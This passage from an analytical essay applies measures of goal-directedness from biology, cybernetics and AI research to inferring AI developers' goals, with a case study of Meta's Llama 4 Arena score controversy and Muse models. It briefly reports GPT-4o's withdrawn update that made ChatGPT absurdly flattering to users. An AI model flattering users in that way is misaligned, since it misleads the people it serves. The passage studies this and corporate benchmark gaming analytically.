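Now suppose the same company falls two months behind its rivals, meaning its best model only matches what they had two months earlier. It catches up after five months. It later takes nine months to catch up from a four-month lag and 13 months from a six-month lag. Each extra month of lag adds two months of catching up, so S is 2 and Q is 0.5. A line through these three points also implies a one-month delay however small the lag, perhaps because managers take a month to notice it. Lee and McShea's instructions force the line through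 zero, which gives an S of 2.21 and a Q of 0.45 for the same points.

A Q of 1 has no special meaning for this company. A bacterium can't travel less than the distance to its goal, but a company that is two months behind could catch up in a week by releasing a model it had been holding back, which could make Q greater than 1. Q might still be useful for comparing two periods in one company's history if the observer measured the lag the same way in both.

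### Which of the conditions does a company break?

Lee and McShea say that anyone using the formulas has to know where the goal is. With a company, the goal is what we are trying to find. We can get around this by calculating P for several candidate goals from the same decisions, as long as we write down what counts as a favorable move toward each goal before looking at the results. *Measuring goal-directedness* (2024), a conference paper on AI systems, takes a similar approach. The user draws the system as a network of causes, proposes a goal, and calculates how accurately the pursuit of that goal could predict the system's decisions. Nobody appears to have applied either measure to an AI developer.

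Some candidate goals also shift as competitors change. Denrell (2025), in *Absolute, average‐based, and rank‐based aspirations*, distinguishes targets that a company sets in absolute terms from targets relative to its competitors' average or to its rank among them. An income of $10 billion is an absolute target. Having the most capable model is a rank-based one, so a rival's release can move a developer further from it even if nothing inside the developer changes. An observer would therefore have to measure the developer's distance from such a goal again at the date of each decision. The stated mission allows at best a rough estimate of P and none of Q, because nobody can say how far a company is from fulfilling it.

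The formulas assume that the mechanism stays the same and responds in the same way each time. A developer violates this assumption whenever it replaces its chief executive or adopts a new training method. One remedy is to divide a company's history at such changes, score each period separately and see whether the scores agree.

Lee and McShea also treat every path as independent. A company's decisions aren't independent, because a price cut in March changes the choices available in June, and a single strategy may produce five announcements. The invented company's 12 decisions might amount to no more than four separate trials. It would be safer to count each setback once, however many decisions followed it.

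The shortage of trials can't be fixed. Lee and McShea had about 265,000 moves by bacteria and 917 by their volunteer, whereas a developer may have a dozen well-documented setbacks in its whole history. A P of 0.67 for a real company would be more precise than the evidence can support. An observer can still follow the procedure behind the formula by fixing the goal in advance, estimating what chance or necessity would have produced, and counting the misses along with the hits.

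### Aspiration levels and search

Organizational researchers have studied how companies respond to setbacks for much longer, and with far more data. Richard Cyert and James March laid the foundation in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They thought economists had neglected how companies make decisions. In their account, a company has several goals, each with an *aspiration level*, the lowest result that its managers find acceptable. When performance falls below that level, managers look for a remedy. They may start close to the problem and search more widely if that fails. They stop when they find a remedy they expect to lift performance above the aspiration level, even if a better one exists.

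This theory describes negative feedback that works in only one direction, like a thermostat that has only a heater. Managers search for solutions when results fall short of a target, but are content when results exceed it. A company's restoring force should therefore be easiest to see in its bad periods.

A period counts as bad only if it falls short of the company's own standard. Managers base their aspiration level on the company's past results and those of comparable companies. A developer whose revenue doubles may treat the year as a failure if its revenue tripled the year before, or if a rival's revenue tripled. Outsiders would see the year as a success and be puzzled by the price changes and dismissals that followed.

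The aspiration level also adapts. After several disappointing years, managers may come to accept a result that would once have alarmed them. The gap between target and performance then closes even though performance hasn't recovered. If we looked only at whether managers were still alarmed, we would mistake this for persistence.

*Signposts for problemistic search* (Zeijen et al., 2025) uses a *survival point* alongside the aspiration level. A company whose performance falls below this point is in danger of ceasing to exist, and one close to it may behave quite differently from one that has merely missed a target. Other researchers have proposed that managers also want to look good, and that after a poor result on one goal they may shift their attention to another where the company is doing well. A developer that missed its revenue target and began to talk about its benchmark scores might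 be doing this. Its silence about revenue would then be weak evidence that revenue didn't matter to it.

The evidence only partly supports the theory. *Understanding heterogeneity in the performance feedback-response relationship* combines results from 154 studies, most of which start from the prediction that companies are more likely to respond to poor performance than to good. The relationship varied widely. It was also better supported for search than for change, so companies below their aspiration level look for remedies more reliably than they adopt them. For an AI developer, commissioning a review or promising new evaluations is search, while retraining a model is change. We should therefore be cautious about counting an announcement as a return to course.

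A company may also change without any shortfall. The University of Zurich's *New article in Academy of Management Review by Prof Keil* describes a second model in the same tradition, based on March's later work, which focuses on the alternatives available to a company. Suppose a developer discovers a cheaper way to run its models in the same month that a rival cuts prices. If the developer then cuts its own prices, it may seem to be trying to keep its customers, but it might have done the same without the rival's cut.

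### Changing the means and changing the goal

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and cyberneticist, built a machine that helps to separate two easily confused kinds of change. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), he called behavior adaptive if it keeps an animal's *essential variables*, such as temperature and blood sugar, within the limits of normal functioning. A kitten may walk up to a fire and burn itself. An experienced cat moves closer when the fire burns low and backs away when it flares up, which keeps its skin temperature within limits.

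Ashby wanted to know how a kitten could turn into a cat without anyone rearranging its brain. His machine, the *homeostat*, had four connected units, each with a magnet meant to rest in the center. When one magnet moved, its unit sent a current that pushed the others. If a magnet swung more than about 45° from the center, a switch in its unit moved to another setting, which changed how the magnet reacted to the currents. Ashby took the settings' values from a table of random numbers, and the four switches together allowed 390,625 combinations. The switches kept changing until the magnets settled.

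In one experiment with a single unit, Ashby reversed a connection so that the machine's own reaction drove the magnet further from the center. The switch went through three settings that didn't help, and the fourth brought the magnet back. He compared the homeostat with an aircraft's autopilot whose controls are connected the wrong way round. After a small disturbance, the autopilot would make the plane roll further and keep rolling it the wrong way. A homeostat in its place would also make the roll worse at first, but it would then change its settings until it found one that leveled the plane.

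Ashby called such a system *ultrastable*. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Ultrastable System* quotes his later work, which describes two feedback loops. A fast loop constantly connects the system with its surroundings. A much slower one acts only occasionally, when certain variables leave their limits, and changes how the system reacts.

A developer has something like both loops. When users complain, it can adjust the system prompt or train the model a little more with its existing reward signals. If these fixes keep failing, it can change the reward signals themselves or how it approves releases. OpenAI promised changes of this slower kind after withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o. Repeated failure isn't in itself evidence against a goal, as the three useless settings show. If a company abandons one remedy after another and stops only when a particular metric recovers, the failures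 make it more likely that the metric, or something closely tied to it, is the company's goal.

Neither loop altered the homeostat's limits, which stayed at about 45° through every change of setting, but a company can alter its own limits. Suppose fewer people return to a chatbot each day after its developer makes it less flattering. If the developer adds a memory feature and then a voice feature until the daily figure recovers, it has changed its means. If it accepts the lower figure and begins to judge its models by whether they solve users' problems, it has changed its target. Even then, the company may have been using both measures as means to something else, such as revenue, which it never stopped pursuing.

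Ashby's essential variables also make survival easier to study. Lee and McShea's formulas can't handle avoidance, such as a rabbit's flight from a fox, and a company trying to survive is mostly avoiding things. Geoghegan and Pangaro (2008) apply essential variables to organizations. An observer can then check whether an AI developer acts when, for example, its cash nears its limit, without naming a point the company is heading toward.

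### A record for each case

With so few trials, the details of each one matter more than a score. As an example, the table records the GPT-4o withdrawal in six entries.

| Entry | What belongs in it | GPT-4o, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What was disturbed | The event, and the candidate goals it pushed the company away from | An update made ChatGPT absurdly flattering, and users complained |
| What changed | Changes the company made, kept apart from promises, and whether they altered its means or its target | OpenAI changed the standing instructions and the model in service, and promised changes to training |
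| What came back | The state that returned, and whether it lasted | An earlier, less flattering version |
| By what route | Each remedy, including those that failed | A new system prompt, then a rollback |
| How long it took | The time from the disturbance to the response, and from the response to the return | Withdrawal within days of release; about a day for the rollback |
| Which candidate goals it separates | Goals that predicted different responses | Very few, since the mission, revenue and survival could each explain a withdrawal |

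Even a complete set of such records could mislead us, because some kinds of cases are more likely to come to our attention. When Lee and McShea calculated plasticity for the bacteria, they could use only the small minority that reached the goal line during filming. They acknowledge that this favored bacteria with short paths, although they doubt that it distorted the slope. The equivalent bias is probably worse for AI developers, since a sudden public reversal is more likely to make the news than a complaint that a company ignores for a year. Well-known cases will therefore tend to make developers look quicker to respond, and more responsive to public anger, than they are.

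Counting only reported decisions can change P a lot. Suppose journalists reported the invented company's 12 decisions, but it made 12 more that nobody noticed, and only two of those favored revenue. In the full record, 12 of 24 decisions favored revenue. With R at 0.5, P falls from 0.67 to zero.

The best way to avoid missing cases where a company did nothing is to start from a list of disturbances instead of a list of reversals. A researcher could list every major model that a developer's rivals released in a given year, or every serious complaint in a public database, and record what the developer did after each one. Such a list will still omit problems that the company noticed and corrected before outsiders heard of them.

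## Can the tests tell apart goals that usually coincide?

Israel Scheffler's example of a cat crouching at a mousehole also illustrates what he called the *difficulty of multiple goals*. As Tugby explains, the cat could be waiting for a mouse or for a bird, and its crouching fits both hypotheses. Knowing that the cat would go after a mouse if one appeared doesn't show that it is waiting for one, because it would also go to a bowl of cream if someone put one down, and it wasn't crouching there for the cream.

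An AI developer is harder to interpret than the cat because its possible goals support one another. Revenue pays for research, which leads to better models, which bring in more revenue. A company whose mission is to make AI benefit everyone can say that all three serve the mission, since it would have little influence without money or good models. A price rise, a new data center and a larger research team are each consistent with at least three of the six candidate goals.

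Suppose a developer makes 12 decisions after various setbacks, each between two options. In eight of them, one option serves both revenue and the mission while the other serves neither, and the developer picks the one that serves both. In the other four, it has to choose between revenue and the mission, and it chooses each twice. Each goal then accounts for ten of the 12 decisions. With a chance baseline *R* of 0.5, persistence is 0.67 for both goals, even though the four decisions that could tell them apart split evenly.

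Adding more shared decisions would raise the scores without making them more useful. With 80 shared decisions and the same four conflicts, each goal would account for 82 of 84 decisions and *P* would be 0.95, but we would still have no reason to prefer either goal.

### Discriminating cases

To tell such goals apart, we can look for *discriminating cases*, which are perturbations that a company would respond to differently depending on which of two candidate goals it has. The lamp in the plankton experiment served the same purpose by changing the light without changing the oxygen.

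A case can help tell the goals apart only if the company knows about the disturbance and is able to respond in more than one way. As with the persistence scores, the observer should write down the predictions before finding out what the company did.

A developer that accepts a lucrative contract it never looked for is like the cat that leaves the mousehole for a bowl of cream. The developer evidently likes money, but its earlier work may have had nothing to do with money. Losing an existing contract is a better test, because the developer then has to decide how much to give up to replace the income.

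Each row of the table shows how a company that cared only about one candidate goal would be expected to act after four kinds of event. These predictions are inferences from the goals, not findings about any company.

| Candidate goal | Weak model | Public criticism | Lost revenue | Safety incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated mission | Withdraws it if it does more harm than good, however well it sells | Fixes real harms even if users are happy, and keeps useful behavior that critics dislike | Gives up profitable products before mission work | Stops until it has fixed the cause, even if a rival gets ahead |
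| Most capable model | Moves staff and computing power to a stronger successor, even if the weak model sells well | Makes changes that cost little capability | Cuts other spending before training runs | Resumes training as soon as it can, especially if a rival is catching up |
| Score on an internal metric | Adjusts the model until the score recovers, even if capability doesn't | Acts if the score drops | Accepts the loss if the score holds up | Chooses the fix that lowers the score least |
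| Revenue | Repairs what paying customers dislike, or cuts the price | Acts in proportion to the sales at risk | Changes prices and products, at the expense of research if necessary | Restores paid services first, and pauses for longer if customers demand it |
| Survival of the firm | Does little unless its funding is in danger | Satisfies whoever could close it down | Does little while it has ample cash, then cuts almost anything | Does what regulators and courts require |
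| Wishes of the owner | Repairs the faults that the owner minds | Follows the owner, even against its users | Carries on with the owner's money if the owner wants it to | Resumes when the owner says so |

Companies with different goals would respond to many events in the same way, so how well a test tells the goals apart depends heavily on the details of the event. A company with nearly any goal would try to improve a weak model that sells badly. If the weak model sells well, a company pursuing revenue would leave it alone, while one that wants the most capable model would hurry to replace it. Public criticism best distinguishes commitment to the mission from pursuit of revenue when the critics are right and the users are happy. A fall in revenue is most informative at a company with plenty of cash, since one close to bankruptcy has little choice about how to respond. A safety incident is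 most informative when a pause would let a rival get ahead and no customer or regulator is asking for one.

If a company decided every conflict between revenue and the mission by tossing a coin, it would have a 1 in 16 chance of favoring revenue in all of the first four. Favoring the same goal in four out of four cases would therefore be suggestive at most, although it would count for more if each decision had required the company to give up a lot.

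### Final goals, means and constraints

An even split, with two decisions for revenue and two for the mission, doesn't have to mean the company has two equally important goals. Suppose the invented developer favored revenue when it had three months of cash left and the mission when it had enough for five years. Revenue may then have been a *constraint*, a condition the company has to meet while it pursues something else. If instead the two decisions for the mission cost $2 million each and the two for revenue brought in $500 million each, the company may serve the mission only when doing so is cheap.

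A *final goal* is something a company pursues for its own sake, and a *means* is something it pursues for the sake of something else. TheorizeIt's *Administrative behavior, theory of* describes an organization's goals as a hierarchy in which each goal is an end for the levels below it and a means to the goals above it. For example, one team at a developer might improve a model's memory so that more users return. Its managers might want users to return so that more of them subscribe, and the chief executive might want subscriptions to pay for training. Anyone who studied only the memory team would conclude that the return rate was the company's final goal.

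Something pursued only as a means to a goal loses its appeal when it stops serving that goal. For example, a company that values returning users only for their subscriptions would pay less attention to the return rate if those users stopped subscribing.

Constraints are harder to tell apart from goals, because a company also acts to meet a constraint again after falling short of it. Suppose a developer needs an income of $3 billion a year to pay for its research and doesn't want more. When income drops to $2 billion, it raises prices. When income drops to $2.5 billion a few years later, it introduces advertising. It has recovered twice in different ways, so it looks both persistent and plastic, and we might wrongly conclude that it aims at revenue.

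In a year when income reaches $5 billion, a company that aims at revenue should keep looking for ways to earn more, whereas one that needs only $3 billion may drop the advertising. One such year isn't decisive, though, because a company that aims at revenue may also turn down money now to attract customers and earn more later.

The political scientist Herbert Simon thought the line between goals and constraints was partly a matter of convention. In a 1964 paper on the concept of organizational goal, he used the example of planning a diet. One can look for the cheapest diet that provides enough nutrition, which makes cost the goal, or for the most nutritious diet that a budget allows, which makes cost a constraint. He argued that an acceptable decision usually has to meet a set of requirements, and that the set is better described as the goal than any one requirement in it.

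In notes on Simon's book *Administrative Behavior*, Simonsen quotes Simon's example of a park foreman who chooses between cutting grass, planting, maintaining roads and clearing up. The foreman has to meet standards of appearance and cleanliness set by law and society, and stay within a budget. If he cut spending whenever he went over budget, someone who saw only the accounts might think his goal was to save money.

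Simon gave a reason for treating some requirements as more like goals than others. Some guide the search for options, while others are only used to check the options found. Staff at one developer may look for ways to raise revenue and then check that each proposal is safe enough, while staff at another may look for ways to make models safer and then check that each proposal is affordable. The two companies could release similar products for a while, but their staff would write very different proposals. Planning documents would therefore show which requirement guides the search better than a list of releases would.

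The idea of an organizational goal may still be useful even if every requirement counts as part of the goal. *The Concept of Organizational Goal*, a 1973 review, finds the attempts by Simon and others to do without the idea unconvincing in important respects. It accepts their view that an organization has several goals and that researchers must identify them empirically. For an AI developer, the test may therefore produce a ranking that depends on circumstances, such as revenue first when cash is short and capability first otherwise.

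### A new goal or a new route?

A company that replaces subscriptions with advertising and recovers its income has probably changed only its means. If its goal had changed, it would not restore the old end state even when it could, and it would defend a different end state when something later threatened that one. We therefore need at least two disturbances, one to each end state, to show that the goal has changed.

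Suppose a developer no longer has the most capable model and can afford to catch up, but spends the money on cheaper models for business customers. It may have given up the goal of having the most capable model, or it may be saving for a larger attempt to regain the lead. If a rival then undercuts its prices and the developer protects its sales by canceling the larger attempt, there is much stronger evidence that its goal has changed.

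We also have to date the change before we count the decisions. Otherwise we could avoid a bad score for any candidate goal by saying that the company had stopped pursuing it just before each decision that didn't fit.

### Incompetence or a different aim?

In a later essay, Simon called behavior substantively rational if it is appropriate to achieving given goals within given conditions and constraints. The predictions in the table assume that companies are rational in this sense, which would let us infer what a company wants from what it does. But a developer that responds slowly to a safety problem may care little about safety, or it may care a great deal and be badly organized.

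Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how serious this difficulty is. They divided a decision maker into a reward function *R* (a different *R* from the chance baseline), which scores outcomes by how much it wants them, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into behavior. The behavior, or *policy*, is

π = p(R)

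An observer sees the policy π and has to infer both the planner *p* and the reward function *R*. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Their proof uses a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward function is, which makes every reward function compatible with the evidence.

This result allows several explanations for a developer that keeps restoring its revenue. The company may want revenue and be good at getting it, it may want nothing and behave this way regardless, or it may want to lose money and be so consistently wrong about how to do it that it makes a profit. Discriminating cases alone can't rule out the stranger explanations, because the result holds even for an observer who knows what the decision maker would do in every situation.

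Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. They found that some absurd explanations were among the simplest, so we can't reject all the strange explanations for being complicated. Reversing the signs of both the wants and the planning also makes little difference to the length. They argued, but did not prove, that a sensible account of human behavior is probably longer because it has to describe people's biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

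They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behavior. People make such assumptions about one another all the time and often agree. For a company, it seems safe to assume that managers can tell whether revenue has risen and aren't trying to go bankrupt. It is less safe to assume that they can predict how a new reward signal will change a model. We still need assumptions to interpret memos and interviews, because writing a memo is also behavior, and we have to assume that the writer was fairly sincere and well informed.

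One way to test for incompetence is to compare similar tasks. If a developer takes two days to fix a fault in its payment system but five months to fix an equally simple fault that makes its chatbot recommend dangerous doses of medicine, and the same engineers could have fixed either, incompetence is a poor explanation of the delay. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a related method that Everitt and colleagues proposed for AI agents the same year. The method estimates an agent's capabilities in controlled conditions, works out the best the agent could do with them, and compares this with what it does. Nobody can put a company into controlled conditions, so an outside observer has to rely on tasks that happened to be similar.

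### Changing what an action leads to

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a different kind of evidence. It defines agents as systems that would choose differently if their actions had different effects. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximize profit would change them if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price.

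They illustrated the definition with a mouse that can go left or right on slippery ice. The mouse ends up on the side it chooses 75% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The mouse therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time if it chooses right (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and 30% of the time if it chooses left. If someone moves the cheese so that it is on the left 90% of the time, and the mouse can learn this, it will start choosing left if it wants cheese but keep choosing right if it simply likes going right.

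Suppose a developer tests its models thoroughly for safety, and its corporate customers insist on these tests. We would expect the tests to continue whether the developer is pursuing revenue or its mission. If the customers stop caring and the developer knows it, we would expect it to test less if it is pursuing revenue, and to keep testing if it is pursuing its mission. The two goals also lead to different behavior if a new method makes the tests much better at preventing harm, but is expensive and no customer notices the improvement. We would then expect the developer to adopt the method only if it is pursuing its mission.

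The definition also supports treating a developer and its training process as one system. Kenton and colleagues note that if someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat wouldn't adapt, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known. By their definition, the thermostat is an agent only when combined with the process that created it. They say the same of most models trained by reinforcement learning, which would generally behave differently only after retraining. When a developer changes what it rewards and retrains its model, the combined system adapts, so that system is the right place to look for the goal behind the change.

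The main obstacle is that outsiders can't alter one consequence of a company's actions and leave the others as they were. They have to wait for a law, a new contract or a change in public opinion to alter it. Such events usually alter several consequences at once, and the company may take months to understand the changes.

*Measuring goal-directedness*, the conference paper on AI systems, contains a mathematical result that explains why the wait may be necessary. If decisions can affect an end only through some intermediate variable, they must appear at least as goal-directed toward that variable as toward the end. The paper calls such variables *pseudo-terminal goals*. For example, if a developer's business decisions affected future research only through revenue, they would look at least as much like the pursuit of revenue as like the pursuit of research, even if every employee cared only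 about research.

To tell whether a developer wants revenue mainly to fund research or for its own sake, we need a case where it could fund the research another way. For example, a foundation might offer to pay for the developer's research for ten years if the developer stopped selling a popular product. The developer would have a strong reason to accept if it wanted revenue mainly for research, and a strong reason to refuse if it wanted revenue for its own sake.

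### Measuring how well a goal predicts

The measure in *Measuring goal-directedness*, called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* or MEG, compares a system's decisions with a model of a decision maker who pursues the goal with some degree of competence and is otherwise as random as possible. The observer chooses the degree of competence that fits the decisions best. For a single decision with *n* options,

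MEG = average of [log m(d) − log(1/n)]

where *m*(*d*) is the probability that the fitted model gave to the option chosen, and 1/*n* is the probability that a random guess would have given it. The average is over how often the system chooses each option.

In the paper's example, a mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting model also gives this choice a probability of 0.8, and its average log probability is −0.50. Random guessing between two options has an average of −0.69, and MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible with two options.

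In a simplified calculation for the developer with 12 decisions, revenue and the mission each predict ten correctly, so each has a MEG of about 0.24 per decision. On the four decisions where the two goals predict different choices, each predicts two correctly and has a MEG of zero. MEG therefore doesn't break the tie. A full calculation for a real company isn't possible from its record, because it would require trying different policies in the company's environment and observing the results.

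An experiment in the same paper used a simulated grid in which the goal was to reach one particular square, and then any of two, three or four squares. As the goal became easier to reach, the best policies scored lower for it, because success became weaker evidence that the system had been trying to reach it. They still scored highly for the narrower goal of reaching the nearest of those squares. Similarly, if nearly every profitable decision would satisfy a vague mission, a long list of decisions that satisfied it is weak evidence for that mission. A narrower goal, such as revenue from business customers, might predict the same decisions much better.

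MEG gives the same score to a system that always moves toward a goal and one that always moves away from it, since both are equally predictable. A developer that reliably harmed its mission would therefore score as highly for that mission as one that reliably served it. One can correct this by making the score negative when the system does worse than chance.

### Is there a fact about what the company wants?

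Any such measure depends on which outcomes the observer lists as possible goals. If a company aims at something not on the list, such as its founder's reputation, it may score poorly on every goal and seem to have none. If the list includes the company's own decisions, the score is useless, because any system that behaves consistently would score perfectly on the goal of doing whatever it does. Each candidate goal should therefore be a state of affairs that the company could fail to bring about.

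Rajcic and Søgaard deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think a measure shows only how well a particular formal model fits a system, and they give several reasons to doubt that we could single out one correct model. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and we could keep dividing these goals indefinitely. Similarly, a developer that seeks revenue might want revenue this quarter, revenue over ten years, or more revenue than a particular rival.

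They also object that the usual models describe one agent in surroundings that don't respond to it. When two mice compete for the same cheese, what one should do depends on what it expects the other to do. A mouse that moves away from the cheese may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. The calculations quickly become unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows. AI developers are in a similar position, because a company may delay a model to make a rival relax, or announce one early to make a rival hurry, and the move then seems to lead away from the goal it serves.

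Looking inside a system doesn't necessarily show which goal it has. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple classifiers, each on one of two tasks, then trained other programs to identify each classifier's task from its internal numbers. These programs did no better than chance. A company's internal records are easier to interpret than a model's weights, since people wrote them to be understood. But employees may describe the same project as research to one audience and as a source of revenue to another.

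Rajcic and Søgaard consider the reply that measures of goal-directedness can be useful even if they rest on debatable assumptions. They are open to this view as long as researchers state the assumptions and use the measures only where they are appropriate. I think this is enough for a test of AI developers. The observer chooses the candidate goals and the level of detail, but once these are fixed, the company's decisions can still prove the predictions wrong. Goals that involve time need particularly careful definitions, because "revenue this quarter" and "revenue over ten years" can lead to opposite predictions about the same expensive training run.

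## What do developers return to when their models underperform?

How a developer responds to releasing a disappointing model, or to a rival releasing a much better one, may depend on what it wants. If it wants the most capable model, we would expect it to rebuild its own, even if that takes a year. If it wants the best score on benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models, tuning its next model for those tests would be quicker and cheaper. If it wants market position, meaning a large share of the people and businesses that use AI, it may do well enough with a weaker model that is cheap, fast or already on most people's phones.

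A very good new model would serve all three goals, so the useful evidence is what the company gave up to get it and which cheaper remedies it chose not to use.

### Meta after Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. Like Meta's earlier models, it was *open-weight*, meaning anyone could download it and run it on their own machines. Meta publicized the launch partly with a score from Chatbot Arena, a website where people submit a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, remarked that people were by then judging billions of dollars of investment by the Arena's scores. Meta's announcement, which Willison reproduced, gave a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, one of the models in the family.

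The experimental version differed from the one people could download. LMArena, which runs the Arena, published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests, and The Decoder (2025) reported that the model's answers were longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons. LMArena complained that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized this model to please voters. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants", according to The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*. The downloadable version did much worse when LMArena tested it. A post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* ranked it 32nd. It did better on an index of many benchmarks, where Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models tracked at its release.

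Meta denied training its models on test questions (Fortune, 2026). But Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who was leaving Meta to start his own company, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" because the team had used different models for different benchmarks. According to The Decoder, he also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole group. LeCun was critical of Meta's AI operation in general, but Meta's later actions fit his account.

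In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Wang and Zuckerberg then offered some researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The unit released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) described it as the product of a "ground-up overhaul" and claimed that the new training methods could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power.

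Meta's capital spending also grew. In July 2025 the company expected to spend $66 billion to $72 billion that year, according to CNA's *Meta shares jump on big revenue forecast, small capex raise*. By October 2026 it expected to spend $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, and its free cash flow for the latest quarter had fallen to minus $2.1 billion (Meta, 2026).

Meta's advertising business was beating forecasts while the company rebuilt its AI team, so it wasn't repairing a loss of income. But it may have been guarding against a future loss, and the spending would be useful even if the models disappointed again. Zuckerberg told analysts in October 2025 that if superintelligence took longer than expected, Meta would use the extra computing power for its core business (Deccan Chronicle, *Meta Forecasts Bigger Capital Costs Next Year*). We can therefore infer from the size of the budget that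 Meta responded strongly, but not which goal it was responding for.

The scores that Meta published with Muse Spark are more informative. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, Muse Spark scored 89.5%, behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 94.3% and the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It led on a health benchmark, but Meta admitted that the model was weaker at coding and long autonomous tasks. A company that cared only about scores could have kept tuning special versions for each test, which would have cost far less than a new laboratory. This is evidence against the view that Meta cared only about benchmarks, but it is not decisive, because Meta had just been caught inflating a score and doing so again would have been riskier.

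Capability and market position are harder to separate as goals. Meta designed Muse Spark to be small and fast, and put it into Meta's own apps. In July 2026 Zuckerberg said that the company was concentrating on strong models "at very low cost". Muse, a mostly free assistant that runs errands such as shopping and booking appointments, attracted more than 10 million users in its first six weeks. We would expect all this from a company that wants users. But Meta kept working on larger models, and in October 2026 it released Muse Wonder, which Zuckerberg called "our first frontier model". Meta's managers claimed that the model matched ChatGPT and Claude at coding and at financial and legal questions, but outsiders had yet to test this claim (*Meta boosts bet on AI with spending outlook, new stock class*, The Business Times, 2026). An assistant that runs errands needs a capable model, so Muse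 Wonder could serve either goal.

### Was openness a goal or a route?

Meta had set itself apart from its rivals by giving its models away, but it kept Muse Spark closed. Only selected partners could use it outside Meta's own apps, which Kahn considered more restrictive than access to competitors' paid models. Four months later, Meta released Muse Glimmer, which anyone can download and modify. Nolan (2026) reports in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay in favor of American open-source AI on the same day.

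Although Meta left openness and came back to it, this is weak evidence of persistence because nobody forced Meta to close Muse Spark. A company that closes its best model by choice presumably values something more than openness.

Glimmer is also a much smaller model. Meta made it by distillation, training a small model to imitate a larger one, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). It would be more revealing if Meta gave away a model it could otherwise charge for. Reports at the time disagreed about whether it would. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) mentioned a promise to release Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, while Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* (2026) said Muse Spark would stay closed.

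Ars Technica also thought the essay was meant to distinguish Meta from OpenAI and Anthropic, which would make openness attractive partly because those rivals are closed. On this evidence, openness looks more like a strategy Meta uses when it helps win over developers than a goal in itself. It could still be a real but minor goal, since Zuckerberg had said in April that there would be open Muse models and kept his word when doing so required little sacrifice.

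### Can a leaderboard score stand in for capability?

Whether Meta was after capability or a high Arena score matters mainly if the scores measure capability poorly. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analyzed about two million Arena contests and concluded that the scores can mislead. They found that some developers privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before Llama 4 came out.

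The Arena assumes that each model *i* has a strength π, and that the chance of its beating model *j* is

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

The leaderboard estimates each model's strength from votes and converts the estimate into a score. Because the number of votes is limited, each estimate is partly luck, and the highest of several is likely to be a lucky one. A developer that submits ten equally good versions of a model and publishes the best score will therefore tend to overstate the model's strength. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice and got scores of 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between.

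The size of this effect is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain and reported it as about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes come in. On the chess rating scale that the Arena uses, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of contests, and an 11-point lead about 52%. LMArena also pointed out that the two scores for the identical model were within each other's margin of error, and that any developer may test in private. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which has models on it.

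LMArena's reply makes the 27 versions less incriminating, because a developer that wanted the most capable model would also try many versions and keep the best. That goal explains much less well why Meta advertised the score of a version it didn't release, since the score couldn't improve the downloadable model. The score could impress customers and investors, though, so even here it may have been a means to market position.

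Singh and colleagues also trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of its contests against a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the Arena. The copy trained with 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the one with 70% won 49.9%. Their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and isn't representative of the live site, and MMLU covers only a part of what a model can do. Even so, the experiment shows that a developer can double its score on one test without improving on another, so a recovery in one ranking is poor evidence that a company has recovered its capability.

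### Google, from ChatGPT to Gemini 4

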